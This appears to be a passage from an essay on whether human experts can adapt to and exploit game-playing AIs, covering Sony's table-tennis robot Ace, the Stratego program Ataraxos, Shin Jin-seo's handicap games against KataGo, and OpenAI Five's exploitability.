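Ace beat seven of the eight players at least once. Most of its losses were to men, which fits the view of Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist. After losing to the robot, she thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a player with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. If she is right, the matches exposed a weakness that future opponents could target. But the sample is small, and Ace won every match against Okano.

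All the players in the table were new to Ace, and only Shiomi came back for a second session. Shiomi won a quarter of the matches in February and none in March. This suggests that Shiomi had not found a reliable weakness, but it is only one player's record, and the robot may have changed in the three weeks between sessions.

There is clearer evidence that Sony's engineers adapted to the players. Guilherme Maeda, who led the evaluation, says that new opponents sometimes revealed flaws. When stronger players hit harder smashes, for example, the team discovered that its simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast balls, so Ace predicted that they would drop sooner than they did.

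After the 2025 matches, Sony AI corrected its physics models with the new data and trained the policy on shots that professionals had played. It also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors, and rewarded the policy for moving into position before the ball arrived. Ace improved greatly, but so many things changed at once that the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning how its opponents played. The results also come from a series of robots rather than one frozen policy, so a flaw that a professional found in April 2025 might have been gone a year later.

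Hirano's account suggests another obstacle to adapting within a match. Against a person, Hirano looks for signs of discouragement or guesses what the opponent expects, and neither works against Ace. A player would have to learn the robot's habits from its shots alone, which probably takes longer than one afternoon.

### Ataraxos and hidden information

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. A piece reveals its rank when it fights, and the player who captures the other's flag wins. Players often bluff, for instance by advancing a weak piece as though it were strong.

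A small example shows why being predictable is costly. Suppose a player has a strong piece or a weak one, each half the time, and can advance it towards an enemy piece. If the opponent retreats, the player gains 1. If the opponent stands and fights, the player gains 2 with the strong piece and loses 2 with the weak one. Not advancing is worth 0. The player always advances the strong piece and advances the weak one with probability $p$. The average gain against each reply is

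$$\text{retreat: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p), \qquad \text{fight: } \tfrac{1}{2}(2-2p)$$

A player who never bluffs earns only 0.5, because an opponent who knows this always retreats. A player who always bluffs earns 0, because the opponent always fights. Bluffing a third of the time makes fighting and retreating equally good for the opponent and guarantees the player 0.67.

A program for Stratego therefore needs a policy that mixes its actions and a way to plan without knowing the full position. A search in Go can start from the current board, but in Stratego a move that wins against one arrangement of the hidden pieces may lose against another. The search has to weigh each move over the arrangements that fit the opponent's play so far, and it should also account for what the move would reveal about the program's own pieces.

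Ataraxos, a Stratego AI, combines self-play reinforcement learning with search during the game, using methods designed for hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, report that training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier projects with budgets in the millions had failed to match the best human players. After 163 million games of self-play, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a leading Stratego player, winning 15, losing one and drawing four.

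Niemeijer had time to think between games over the three weeks, so this was a better test of adaptation than a single afternoon would have been. But 20 games are too few to detect a slight bias. In the example, a player who bluffs 20 percent of the time instead of 33 guarantees only 0.6. To tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence, an opponent would need to know what the player did with the weak piece about 50 times. An attacker with a copy of the program could collect that many observations in minutes. The attacker could also use the policy to work out which hidden pieces were likely, as the attackers built by Timbers and colleagues did in poker.

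### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin received a two-stone handicap, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Several headlines left out the handicap and the time limit, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

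Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo's time limit probably mattered less than the handicap. At the search speed Wang and colleagues reported for a powerful home computer, 20 seconds would allow up to about 55,000 visits, far more than the 128 or so that KataGo needs to play better than any human. The match may have used different hardware and a slower network, but the margin is very large.

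The two-stone handicap gave Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the deciding third game (信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Shin won the second game by 4.5 points (천, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026) and the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). KataGo therefore recovered roughly 14 points of the handicap in the second game and 7 in the third. Shin protected a lead very well but did not outplay KataGo from an equal position.

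Shin changed plans after losing the first game and opened the second with a long, complicated sequence that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo still fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that it had seemed lost at one point. KataGo opened the third game differently from the first two, and Shin again played solidly. The players competed mainly for territory and avoided fierce fighting.

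This is adaptation, but it is not the kind of attack that Wang and colleagues discovered. None of these press reports mentions the ring attack or a rule against it, and Shin's play as they describe it does not resemble the attack. A player protecting a lead has good reason to avoid the complicated fights in which rings form.

The human expert who learned the ring attack beat KataGo before Shin did. 천 claims only that Shin was the first to beat it in an official game. The expert was much weaker than Shin at ordinary Go, so a player's results against a program can depend more on knowing a particular weakness than on general strength.

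### How much practice the players had

Most of these people had very little time to learn about their opponent. MaNa had played five games against AlphaStar before the exhibition, each against a different agent, and Shin played three against KataGo. KataGo's ring adversary needed just under 2 percent as many games as KataGo's training used. At that ratio, an attacker would play up to 3.3 million games against Ataraxos, whereas Niemeijer played 20. Shin could have practised at home, because KataGo is the only program here that anyone can download, but the other players had to learn what they could during their matches.

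A short match gives only a rough estimate of a player's chance of winning, even if nobody adapts. If Niemeijer had the same chance in every game, one win in 20 would be consistent with a true win rate from 0.1 to 25 percent. When a player is learning, that chance changes from game to game, so the order of results can matter more than the total. For example, someone who loses 19 games and then finds a tactic that always works has the same record as someone who wins once by luck.

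A human win can be strong evidence of a weakness, especially when the player can repeat it. MaNa found a weakness after very few games, where a computer search might have needed thousands. Human losses are much weaker evidence that a program is robust. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, for example, went unnoticed for a long time. Players in a match also want to win, so they may choose a safe plan over a strange one that would test the program more severely.

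After the public games, OpenAI trained a second Dota program, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five. Within two months, Rerun was winning more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96, although people had beaten it in only 0.6 percent of their games. Berner and colleagues trained Rerun by self-play rather than to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses, so it won by playing better in general. An adversary trained specifically against OpenAI Five might have needed even less computation.
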